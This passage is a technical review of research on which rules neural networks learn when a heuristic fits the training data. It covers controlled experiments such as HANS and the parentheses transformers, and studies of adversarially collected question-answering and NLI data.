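| Which list starts with the larger number | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| Which list's first five numbers have the larger sum | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.8 |
| Whether either sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Commonsense pronouns | 50.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 |

Accuracy is the percentage correct on examples without the shortcut. On tasks where BERT could learn the intended rule, suppressing the shortcut sometimes helped. On the two hardest tasks, BERT learned nothing useful with or without suppression, even though the methods removed nearly all of the shortcut's influence. Suppressing a shortcut does not give a model the knowledge or computation it needs to answer correctly.

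These limits apply to a particular model and training set. GPT-4's 87.5% on WinoGrande shows that models can now solve many pronoun puzzles of this general kind, and a model that already has the skill may need only a little training to use it. If a model lacks the skill, giving hard examples more weight increases the pressure to fit them in some other way, such as learning a second shortcut or memorising the answers.

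## Controlled experiments on which of two rules a network learns

It is hard to tell which rule a network has learned from ordinary text, because nobody can list all the rules that fit the data. Several groups have avoided this problem by building datasets in which they know both the heuristic and the intended rule. They can then test the network on inputs where the two rules give different answers.

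### How many heuristic-defying examples are enough

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, trained small recurrent networks on sequences of ten numbers. The heuristic is to answer 1 if the number 2 occurs anywhere in the sequence. The intended rule is to answer 1 if the sequence has a certain property, and the team tried four properties:

- The number 1 occurs somewhere.
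- The first two numbers are the same.
- The first number equals the last.
- Two neighbouring numbers, anywhere in the sequence, are the same.

They measured each property's difficulty as the number of bits needed to transmit 200,000 labels using a network that learns the property during the transmission. The four properties took about 280, 80,000, 120,000 and 250,000 bits.

Every training set started with 100,000 sequences that had both the number 2 and the property, and 100,000 that had neither. The heuristic is right on all of these. Jha and colleagues then added sequences on which the heuristic is wrong, up to 100,000 with the 2 but not the property and up to 100,000 with the property but not the 2. The table shows the correct answer for each kind of sequence and the answers that three other rules would give.

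| Sequence has | Correct answer | Heuristic | "Needs both" | "Either will do" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and the property | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The property only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If designers add only "2 only" sequences, they rule out the heuristic, but "needs both" still fits the training data as well as the intended rule does. Adding more "2 only" sequences can't distinguish the two rules. If they add only "property only" sequences, "either will do" still fits the data. This matches the results for the hardest property, where no number of "2 only" sequences improved accuracy on "property only" inputs when the training set had ten or fewer "property only" sequences.

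The number of "2 only" sequences needed to teach the intended rule depended heavily on the property. For the easiest property, ten were enough, alongside 100,000 sequences that had both features. For the hardest, even 100,000 were not always enough. The networks stopped relying on the 2, but their answers depended much less on the property than they should have, except in runs that also had a very large number of "property only" sequences.

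Small additions could lower accuracy on some inputs. As Jha and colleagues added the first 2,000 or so "property only" sequences, about 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on the inputs whose answer is 1. But it stayed flat or fell on the inputs whose answer is 0, including the easy ones with neither feature. We would expect this if the networks were becoming more likely to answer 1 when there was no 2, but were not yet using the property. Beyond that level, accuracy rose on all four kinds of input. The team describes this reading as informal, and the curves average over many different training sets. Still, a designer who tested only the targeted kind of input would have seen steady progress.

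In practice, designers usually have only one of the two kinds of examples that contradict the heuristic. Templates can easily generate sentence pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, but entailed pairs without overlap probably need a human writer. Jha and colleagues say that most applied work at the time added only the first kind, which still allows the network to learn a rule that requires both word overlap and entailment.

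### The same question for pretrained models

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) extended the experiment to the pretrained language models BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in twenty generated datasets, each of which paired an intended rule with a heuristic.

In one dataset, the intended rule is that the verb must agree with its subject, and the heuristic is to accept a sentence if the noun just before the verb is singular. Both rules accept "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". If "wound" is changed to "wounds", only the heuristic accepts the sentence. For each dataset, the team varied the share of sentences that the heuristic gets wrong from 0 to 50%, and recorded the lowest share at which the model was almost perfect.

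This share tended to be lower when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the heuristic's cue. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the cue, models learned the intended rule without any heuristic-defying sentences. BERT and T5 could learn all twenty intended features when the cue was absent, so their failures did not come from an inability to learn those features.

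These results support the earlier suggestion that pretraining can make the intended rule the simpler one for a network to learn. But as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, they don't establish that models use a feature because it is easy to extract. The tests were also easier than those for the number sequences. The team left out grammatical sentences without the cue because they were difficult to generate, so a model that required both the cue and correct grammar would have passed.

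### Retraining on examples like those in HANS

McCoy and colleagues tried the remedy on MNLI by adding 30,000 sentence pairs, equal to about 8% of the original training set. The added pairs came from the same thirty categories as HANS but did not repeat any of its pairs. The overlap heuristics gave the wrong label for half of them and the right label for the easy half, so the network couldn't fit them by reversing the heuristics.

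BERT's accuracy rose to 100% (rounded) on all six parts of HANS, and from 84.1% to 84.4% on ordinary MNLI pairs. Most of the reweighting methods in the previous section scored far lower on HANS and lost about a point on MNLI. Older networks did worse than BERT. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it could not represent the distinction that the new pairs required. Its accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.4% to 66.0%, and it got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right.

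But BERT could have reached 100% by learning the thirty templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the thirty categories and testing BERT on those six. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

| Withheld category | Correct answer | MNLI alone | MNLI plus the other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Not entailed | 0 | 100 |
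| Adverbs such as "probably" | Not entailed | 8 | 84 |
| Passive, roles confused | Not entailed | 0 | 0 |
| Passive, roles correct | Entailed | 100 | 0 |
| Clause after a word like "unless" | Not entailed | 50 | 100 |
| Clause after a word like "because" | Entailed | 100 | 3 |

On the fifteen withheld categories where the heuristics give the wrong answer, BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% to 56%, so it had learned something that carried over to new constructions, though not reliably. On the fifteen withheld categories where they give the right answer, its average accuracy fell from 98% to 73%. The added pairs had made BERT worse at some kinds of easy input that they did not include.

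The passives show how this can happen. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors." When McCoy and colleagues withheld such pairs from training, BERT labeled all of them as non-entailment. The training data still contained many passives paired with a hypothesis that doesn't follow, such as "The authors supported the tourists," and McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. In a separate run, they kept the entailed passives and withheld the non-entailed ones, and BERT labeled all of the withheld pairs as entailment.

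BERT failed differently on the pairs with "because" and "unless". The team withheld both categories in the same run, and BERT answered "not entailed" to almost everything in both. Its 100% on the "unless" pairs would look like a success to anyone who tested only the pairs that defy the heuristic. HANS scores vary a lot between training runs, so the averages are more reliable than any single row of the table. BERT also did well on some of the withheld easy categories, including one for which the training data still contained similar pairs with the opposite label.

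BERT also improved on a dataset from other researchers, which tests comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short non-entailed pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Accuracy on the entailed pairs was 100% before and after.

### Counting and nesting in 270 transformers

All of these experiments gave the network some examples on which the heuristic fails. Li and colleagues studied training without such examples, using the parentheses task in which counting and nesting agree on every training string. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, varying the number of layers, the number of attention heads (the parts that select which earlier symbols to use), the strength of weight decay, and the random seeds. The training set contained 200,000 distinct strings, each repeated five times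 to make a million.

Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested each network on 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting. The correct answer for these strings is always "false", so a network that follows Nested scores 100% on this nesting test and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0%.

| Layers | Networks | Scored exactly 0% | Scored 90% or more | Scored in between |
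|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 72 |

The team grouped the networks by their answers on this test and found one cluster near Equal-Count, one near Nested and a small third cluster that followed a different heuristic. They conclude that a network tends to follow one rule or another rather than a blend. This describes the one-layer networks well, but most of the deeper ones deviated noticeably from both rules. Only three of the 270 rejected every string on the nesting test.

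Depth had the largest effect on which rule a network learned. No one-layer network learned Nested, two-layer networks tended to learn it, and three-layer networks varied enormously. The number of attention heads had no significant effect. Weight decay made Equal-Count more common in networks with one or three layers, but Nested more common in those with two. It seems to push networks towards a simple rule, but which rule is simple depends on the architecture. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, all scored above 60%.

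Chance differences in the initial weights or data order alone could also shift a network's score by more than 90 points, without visibly affecting its accuracy on familiar strings. Networks that learned Nested often did so long after mastering the training data, so stopping training once validation accuracy levels off could leave a network with the wrong rule.

In a second task, Li and colleagues trained 79 language models to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause, and both rules fit the training data equally well. These models also separated into two groups, one for each rule.

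### Networks that used the first symbol

The third cluster contained 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay. On the nesting test, they answered "true" if the string began with an opening parenthesis and "false" otherwise. They scored about 55% because that share of the test strings begin with a closing parenthesis. They can't have used the first symbol alone on familiar strings, because that rule gives the right answer for every "true" string but only half of the "false" ones.

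Li and colleagues suggest that these networks learned the first-symbol heuristic early in training and later stopped using it on familiar strings but kept using it on unfamiliar ones. Some of their evidence supports this. Many one-layer networks that ended up following Equal-Count scored about 55% for a time earlier in training. Weight decay, which tends to remove parts of a network that are no longer useful in training, eliminated the heuristic.

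A simpler explanation for the final behaviour is that the network answers "true" when both the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis. This rule is right on every training string, because every "true" string meets both conditions and every "false" one has unequal counts. All the strings in the nesting test have equal counts, so only the first symbol affects the answer there. The network could therefore be applying the same rule everywhere, even though it appears to switch rules on unfamiliar inputs. This is another "needs both" rule, like the one in the number experiments.

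If designers added only heuristic-defying strings that begin with a closing parenthesis, such as `)(`, they would rule out Equal-Count but not this combined rule. To rule out both, they would need strings such as `())(`, which begin with an opening parenthesis but later close one that was never opened.

Li and colleagues could often tell which rule a network would follow without using the nesting test. They looked for attention heads that tracked where a familiar string's path dipped below zero. Among the deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the nesting test, though the method missed about a third of the networks that scored above 50%. The heads did not always help the network apply Nested, since some networks became better at rejecting badly nested strings when the team forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly. A check like this could still help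 designers who don't have heuristic-defying examples to test with.

### Measuring how an example changes the choice

Wang and Murfet asked whether designers could control which rule a network learns by changing the mix of training strings, still without using any string on which the two rules disagree. They measure simplicity by the local learning coefficient λ, which depends on the training data as well as the rule, whereas the compression account uses description length.

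To define λ, take all the settings of the network's weights that are close to the trained ones and have a loss within a small amount ε of theirs. Write vol(ε) for the volume of this region. Then

λ = −log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)], in the limit as ε shrinks to zero.

If halving ε cuts the volume to an eighth, λ is 3. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many changes to its weights barely affect the loss.

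Given two solutions with equal loss, an ideal Bayesian learner with n examples favours the one with the lower λ by odds of roughly n to the power of the difference in λ. With 200,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 450 to 1. Wang and Murfet assume that ordinary training has a similar preference, which some evidence supports but no proof establishes.

Next, they score every training string x against both solutions. They take a network that has learned one of the rules, make many small random changes to its weights, and record how the loss on x varies together with the loss on the whole dataset. From this, they estimate how much λ would rise if x had slightly more weight in training. This estimate is χ_N(x) for a network that has learned Nested and χ_E(x) for one that has learned Equal-Count.

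To favour Nested, designers want λ to fall for Nested and rise for Equal-Count by the same small amount δ. The smallest change in the training weights that should achieve this is

change(x) = δ · [(a + b) · χ_E(x) − (b + c) · χ_N(x)] / (ac − b²),

where a is the sum of χ_N(x)² over all strings, c is the sum of χ_E(x)², and b is the sum of χ_N(x) · χ_E(x). If the two sets of scores are uncorrelated and equally large, so that b = 0 and a = c, this becomes

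change(x) = (δ/a) · [χ_E(x) − χ_N(x)].

Designers give more weight to strings that increase the complexity of Equal-Count more than that of Nested. To reverse the preference, they give more weight to strings that increase the complexity of Nested more than that of Equal-Count.

### "Almost nested" and "almost equal" strings

Wang and Murfet scored 1,024 training strings, using three networks that scored about 91% on the nesting test and three that scored between 0% and 11%. They then looked at the strings with the largest gaps between the two scores and picked out two types:

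- **Almost nested.** The string would be properly nested without two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`.
- **Almost equal.** The counts differ by two, and the path spends at least as many steps below zero as above it, as in `))()`.

Both rules reject the almost nested and the almost equal strings, so none of these strings is heuristic-defying. In theory, the almost nested strings should make Nested more complex, and the almost equal strings should make Equal-Count more complex.

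The team generated about 18,000 new almost nested strings and put two copies of each into the training set in place of other "false" strings. For a second training set, they did the same with four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings. They trained 100 networks on each version. Scores on the nesting test run from 0 (counting) to 1 (nesting).

| Training set | Mean score | Predicted change in complexity | Measured change |
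|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – | – |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 | Nested rises | Nested rises |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 | Equal-Count rises | Both fall, Nested much more |

With the almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count, in the way Wang and Murfet had predicted. Complexity rose substantially for networks that followed Nested and hardly changed for those that followed Equal-Count.

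The almost equal strings also moved the average in the predicted direction, but by a mechanism the team had not predicted. The team had meant to make counting harder but instead made nesting easier. They suggest that the formula may have failed here because it assumes tiny changes to the data, whereas they had raised the share of almost equal strings among the "false" strings from a few per cent to roughly 70%.

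The surprising result may come from how long the path stays below zero in each type of string. In both types, the two counts differ by exactly two, so a network that counts should find them about equally hard. An almost nested string dips below zero only in its last two symbols, so a network that looks for dips has very little to detect. An almost equal string spends much of its length below zero, which makes the dip easy to find. On this reading, both types mainly affect the difficulty of nesting, and the almost equal strings help because they are *easy* examples for the intended rule. Wang and Murfet did not test this explanation.

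The experiment also didn't control for variety among the "false" strings. Repeating the new strings two or four times reduced that variety, and the team did not train networks on a comparison set with the same number of repeated random strings. Reduced variety can't easily explain why the two sets had opposite effects, but it may have contributed to the size of each effect.

### Choosing examples by appearance

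Training on the almost nested strings removed nesting from all 100 networks, even though a designer who wanted to teach nesting would probably choose them. Each string is properly nested until its last two symbols, so a careless reader might accept it. But counting also rejects these strings, and does so more simply. An example can therefore require careful use of the intended rule from someone who already follows it, yet push a network that hasn't learned either rule toward the other one.

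This failure differs from the reversal of a heuristic because the heuristic was right on every training string. To avoid this failure, designers have to check that the heuristic gives the wrong answer on the examples they choose, not just that the examples look difficult. Training on strings such as `())(`, where counting gives the wrong answer, would penalise counting directly, but neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and Murfet did this.

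### How far the findings extend to larger networks

The clearest result comes from very small networks. The three-layer transformers in the parentheses task have about 150,000 parameters and were trained from scratch on parentheses alone. The closest parallel in a larger, pretrained model is BERT. Classifying non-entailed passives correctly seems to require tracking who did what, but when BERT was trained on them without entailed passives, it learned to reject every passive. The parallel is limited, however, because those passives all had the same label and BERT had not been trained on similar strings on which both rules agreed.

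Wang and Murfet also tested their method on a small language model with 3 million parameters. They targeted its ability to continue repeated phrases, such as predicting "cat" after "the" when "the cat" has appeared earlier. Giving no weight to the training tokens that exercised this ability almost entirely prevented it from forming. Giving them two or four times the usual weight made it form earlier. But the model trained with the usual token weights had the lowest loss on ordinary text, so strengthening this ability made predictions slightly worse elsewhere.

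The measurements for that experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, and Murfet and other colleagues have measured λ in models with about a billion parameters, but they have not shown that they can use it to change which rule a large model learns. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applied the same kind of score to networks that generate physical states. Using the score to choose training data sped up or slowed down the learning of one ability, which extends the method to a new type of data but not to a choice between two rules.

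Other results suggest that the variety of the training data can also affect which rule a network learns. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), networks could solve a task by learning an abstract rule or by remembering which symbols usually played which role. In some training sets, the symbols always indicated the role, so both methods worked perfectly. Networks trained on these sets with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed when the test reversed the roles. Networks trained with a larger vocabulary passed, even though they had seen no examples where remembering the symbols' usual roles gave the wrong answer.

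One possible explanation, based on the compression account, is that a list of symbols and their roles gets longer as the vocabulary grows, while the abstract rule does not. Adding varied easy examples can therefore make a heuristic harder to learn. This would not work for counting parentheses, because Equal-Count stays the same length however many different strings the training set contains.

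## Questions written to fool a model

Filtering and reweighting can only use the hard examples that a dataset already contains. To get new ones, researchers pay people to write examples that a particular model answers wrongly, which is called adversarial data collection. The writers don't need to know which heuristic the model uses, because they can find its weak points by trial and error. Training on what they write usually raises accuracy on other questions written to fool models, but researchers disagree about whether it helps with anything else.

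### The feedback loop

For question answering, a worker reads a short passage, writes a question and highlights the answer in the passage. The model then immediately answers the same question. If the two answers share too few words (usually an F1 score below 40%), the worker has fooled the model and may earn a bonus. Researchers can also retrain the model on the new questions and have workers try to fool the new version.

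Question writers get better at fooling a model with practice. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions to fool one model. When they worked alone, the share that succeeded rose from zero in the first session to 61% in the fourth. The model was good at names and dates but tended to answer too briefly, so they asked for things like the "full location" of a television show's plot. They say many of the questions that worked were unnatural. The scoring was also sometimes wrong. In one case the model answered *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* when the right answer was a sequel, and it was marked correct because most of the words matched.

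This process changes the data in two ways. People steer towards whatever seems to confuse the model, and designers may then keep only the questions that fooled it. An automatic filter changes the data only in the second way.

### A randomized study

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment that can separate the two effects. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a pretrained model of similar strength, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model to fool. A total of 741 people wrote questions. The groups shared a pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and workers wrote five questions per passage. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage. Workers trying to fool a model earned another $0.15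 for each success, so they could double their pay.

Each group produced about 50,000 questions. From these, the team built three training sets for each adversary, matched passage by passage. Suppose that three of the five adversarial questions about a passage fooled BERT:

- The "fooled" set gets those three questions.
- The "random" set gets three of the same five, drawn at random, whether or not they fooled BERT.
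- The "ordinary" set gets three of the questions that workers wrote about the passage with no model to beat.

With BERT as the adversary, each set has about 11,300 training questions, so a difference in results can't come from the amount of data or the choice of passages. The team trained each of three models ten times on each set and tested them on held-out ordinary questions. The table gives exact-match accuracy, the percentage of answers identical to the recorded one, with the standard deviation across runs.

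| Model trained | Fooled set | Random set | Ordinary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5 ± 10.0 | 62.4 ± 4.5 | 68.6 ± 0.5 |
| RoBERTa | 67.9 ± 1.5 | 72.5 ± 0.4 | 74.4 ± 0.5 |
| ELECTRA | 56.1 ± 4.4 | 65.8 ± 1.9 | 69.3 ± 0.7 |

All three models did worst after training on the questions that had fooled BERT. BERT lost 21 points, which is too large a gap to be explained by chance, but its results varied so much from run to run that the size of the loss is uncertain. RoBERTa's results varied much less, and it lost 6.5 points. The choice of adversary also matters. On the sets built with ELECTRA as the adversary, RoBERTa's scores were in the same order but much closer together, at 75.8%, 76.5% and 77.3%.

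### Gains on adversarial tests and losses on most others

The ordinary set has an advantage in that comparison because the test questions come from the same source as its training questions. Kaushik and colleagues therefore also tested on data from other sources. Three test sets came from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), which asked people to write questions that would fool RoBERTa, BERT and BiDAF, an older network without BERT's kind of pretraining. Another twelve were question-answering datasets on subjects from biomedicine to trivia. The next table gives RoBERTa's exact-match accuracy after training on each of the three sets built with BERT as the adversary.

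| Test | Fooled set | Random set | Ordinary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Written to fool BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Average of the other eleven datasets | 38.3 | 43.0 | 45.7 |

Training on either adversarial set helped RoBERTa on the questions written to fool models. On the twelve outside datasets, the fooled set beat the ordinary set only on DROP. For BERT, the ordinary set did significantly better than the adversarial data on nine of the twelve. Even on DROP, it matched the random set and beat the fooled set.

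DROP is an understandable exception. Workers also wrote its questions to get a model to answer wrongly, and many of them involve comparing or calculating with numbers. Kaushik and colleagues classified 100 questions from each of their own sets and found that 11 in the fooled set, 18 in the random set and 7 in the ordinary set needed numerical reasoning. Workers had apparently noticed that BERT was weak with numbers, so their questions gave RoBERTa more practice at what DROP tests.

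The team then added the 23,100 questions from Natural Questions that BERT had originally trained on. RoBERTa's accuracy on held-out questions from that source rose from 41.4% after training on the fooled set alone to 72.6% after training on the mixture, close to the 73.5% it reached with the original data alone.

Adding the fooled set to the training data did not fix accuracy on the crowdworkers' ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 58.3% on these after training on the original data plus the fooled set, compared with 75.0% when the ordinary set was added instead. On the eleven outside datasets other than DROP, RoBERTa averaged 47.4% with the original data alone. Adding the fooled set lowered this to 42.1%, while adding the random set left it almost unchanged at 47.1% and adding the ordinary set raised it to 48.4%. BERT started from a much lower score and gained from all three additions, but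 most from the ordinary questions. ELECTRA's published scores for these mixtures are of little help because they are often identical to BERT's, which looks like a copying error.

### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

Comparing the random and ordinary sets shows the effect of people trying to fool a model, while comparing the fooled and random sets shows the effect of designers keeping only the questions that fooled it.

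For RoBERTa, nearly all of the benefit comes from writers trying to fool the model, whether or not they succeed. On the three tests written to fool models, training on the random set gave scores 8 to 11 points higher than training on the ordinary set, and keeping only the questions that fooled the model changed the scores by less than 2 points in either direction. On ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 1.9 points lower with the random set than with the ordinary set, and another 4.6 points lower with only the questions that fooled the model. For BERT, the two drops were 6.2 and 14.9 points. Kaushik and colleagues also conclude that writing adversarially may matter more than whether a question fools the model.

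The separation isn't perfect, because the random set also contains questions that fooled BERT. If k of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, a random draw of k questions includes k²/5 that did on average, or 1.8 out of 3 when k is 3. Judging by the number of questions and passages, about half of the random set or more had fooled BERT. The study didn't include a set with no such questions, which might behave differently.

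Trying to fool the model also made the questions only slightly harder, and it affected what workers asked about more than how often the model failed. The BERT model that workers had been attacking answered 29.6% of the randomly sampled adversarial questions exactly right, compared with 32.5% of the ordinary ones. For the ELECTRA adversary, the figures were 40.2% and 44.8%. The adversary had already failed at least once on each of these passages, so ordinary questions about them were hard too.

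This is clearest in the mix of question types. The table shows the number of questions by first word in the three BERT development sets, which have 1,130 questions each.

| First word | Fooled set | Random set | Ordinary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |

"When" questions fell from 13% of the set to 4%. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers wrote fewer of these questions, and about half of those were then dropped because they didn't fool it. A model trained on the fooled set therefore gets little practice at a common and fairly easy kind of question. This is a milder version of what happens when designers delete easy examples outright. Kaushik and colleagues don't break accuracy down by question type, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from this change.

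Wrong recorded answers probably account for some of it. A worker earned the bonus whenever the model's answer differed from the recorded one, even if the recorded answer was wrong, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model will concentrate these errors, as an automatic filter does.

### "Beat the AI"

Bartolo and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from similar data. For each of their three adversaries, they collected 10,000 training questions about passages from SQuAD, keeping only questions that the adversary got wrong. As a control, they took 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. RoBERTa's exact-match accuracy was:

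| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.6 | 43.9 | 25.0 |
| Written to fool BiDAF | 64.8 | 48.4 | 44.5 |
| Written to fool BERT | 59.5 | 45.8 | 42.2 |
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 56.2 | 43.6 | 41.2 |

Training on the adversarial questions produced a large gain on DROP, little or no gain on Natural Questions and a loss on ordinary SQuAD questions. So the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found a loss on ordinary questions and a large gain for RoBERTa on DROP. In both, Natural Questions was among the outside tests where adversarial data did relatively well. Bartolo and colleagues used only DROP and Natural Questions as outside tests, so they were less likely to find the losses that appeared on Kaushik and colleagues' other datasets.

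Accuracy on all three tests fell as the adversary got stronger. To beat a stronger model, people had to move further from the usual questions. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but 8% of those written to fool BiDAF. Stronger adversaries may also have led people to write more bad questions. At least one of three other people gave the recorded answer to 88% of the questions written to fool BiDAF, compared with 83% of those written to fool RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues removed the questions that failed this check from their test sets, but did not check the training questions.

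BiDAF learned little from training on questions that had fooled it. Its accuracy on SQuAD was 40.9% after training on the ordinary set but only 11.5% after training on those questions, and it then answered just 5.3% of similar test questions correctly. BERT and RoBERTa learned far more from the same data.

Whether a question fools a model depends partly on luck. When the team retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, the new model correctly answered 19.7% of the development questions that had fooled the first one. Some of the selected questions therefore reflect chance differences between training runs rather than a weakness that BERT models share.

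Finally, the team added each adversarial set to SQuAD's full training set of about 87,600 questions. RoBERTa's accuracy on SQuAD no longer fell. It was 73.2% with SQuAD alone and between 73.5% and 73.9% with the additions. Adding questions written to fool RoBERTa raised its accuracy on questions of that kind from 16.1% to 34.7%.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used the method for natural language inference and updated the model between rounds. Workers received a premise and a label, and tried to write a hypothesis that the model would label differently. The first round used BERT. The second and third used groups of RoBERTa models whose training data included the earlier rounds. The three rounds produced 162,865 training pairs.

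Updating the model pushes workers to look for new weaknesses. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) gives the example of numerical reasoning. A model trained on the first round's pairs should get better at it, so pairs that rely on it should be less likely to fool the model. Numerical reasoning appeared in 38% of the pairs that fooled the first model, 32% of those that fooled the second and under a fifth of those that fooled the third.

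To control for the amount of data, Nie and colleagues replaced part of an ordinary training set with adversarial pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy on the first-round development set rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, and it rose by about 15 points on each of the other two rounds. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI and MNLI pairs stayed within half a point of its earlier level. When trained only on the adversarial pairs, RoBERTa did worse on ordinary pairs, scoring 83.5% on SNLI and 86.3% on MNLI, compared with 92.6% and 90.8% after training on those two datasets.

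When the team added the adversarial pairs to all their ordinary data, RoBERTa's accuracy on the numerical reasoning stress test rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, a gain similar to the one on DROP. Its accuracy on the word-overlap test barely changed, from 67.9% to 67.4%, so training on pairs written to fool a model doesn't necessarily weaken the particular heuristic that designers have in mind.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

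One or three rounds may be too few. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested this by running twenty rounds, using only ten paragraphs so that a model could improve quickly. Workers wrote 550 hypotheses per round under each of three conditions: with no model, with a RoBERTa model that never changed, and with one that the team retrained after every round. At least three other people checked each label. The final training sets had about 7,000 hypotheses each, though the set written with no model was slightly larger than the others.

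For the main test, researchers wrote 1,000 challenging hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs without using a model. Training on ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but its accuracy then levelled off. By round twenty, the model trained on data written against the updated adversary made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It scored 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The model trained on data written against the unchanging adversary scored between these two models, significantly higher than the one trained on ordinary data.

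Some of the advantage is specific to RoBERTa. A different model, ALBERT, scored 83.1% when trained on the ordinary data, 84.6% with the unchanging adversary and 85.8% with the updated one.

The adversarial hypotheses were more varied and contained fewer known shortcuts. A model that read only the hypothesis guessed 75.4% of the labels correctly in the ordinary set and 69.7% in the set from the updated adversary. However, all three RoBERTa models scored about the same as the model they had started from on other datasets, namely HANS and MNLI pairs from unfamiliar sources.

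### An automated adversary

*PeerReveal* (2026) uses a language model instead of human writers. It trains a detector of AI-written peer reviews on regular reviews, then trains it further on reviews from a language model that has learned to produce adversarial examples. As a control, the same language model wrote an equal number of reviews and rewrites without that adversarial training. The detector's average F1 over three classes was 71.0 before the extra training, 72.4 after the ordinary additions and 81.2 after the adversarial ones, so more ordinary data can't explain the gain. Because the detector had already learned from regular reviews, the result supports adding adversarial data to ordinary data, not replacing ordinary data with it.

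### Rounds, mixing or the choice of test

The choice of test explains most of the disagreement about human-written data. Models trained on adversarial data did well on tests written to fool models, on tests that stress the same skills (such as numerical reasoning) and, after many rounds of data collection, on hard questions about the same passages. They did worse or no better on ordinary questions and on most datasets from other sources. Even Wallace and colleagues, who report the best results, found no benefit on outside data. Phang and colleagues also found that tests written to fool a model lower every model's score but tend to lower the targeted model's score most. A low score may therefore reflect which model the writers targeted as much as it reflects the task.

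Some studies report no loss of accuracy on ordinary data because they mixed such data into the training set. In all three studies that tried this, the mixture protected accuracy on the kind of data the researchers added. SQuAD questions protected accuracy on SQuAD, and SNLI and MNLI pairs did the same for SNLI and MNLI. Kaushik and colleagues found the same for Natural Questions, but accuracy still suffered on many other datasets they tested. Li and Michael (2022) found in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* that training on adversarial data also makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy, especially on ambiguous inputs, and that mixing in naturally occurring data reduces this problem.

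The effect of the number of rounds is less clear. Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round, and their results resemble the first four rounds of Wallace and colleagues, when ordinary data was ahead. But examples written against a model that was never updated also overtook ordinary data in the end, so updating the model can't fully explain the improvement. Wallace and colleagues ended up with about 700 training examples per paragraph, while the BERT sets from Kaushik and colleagues had about three per passage. Adversarial examples may need to cover a subject densely before they outperform ordinary ones, and each costs about twice as much.

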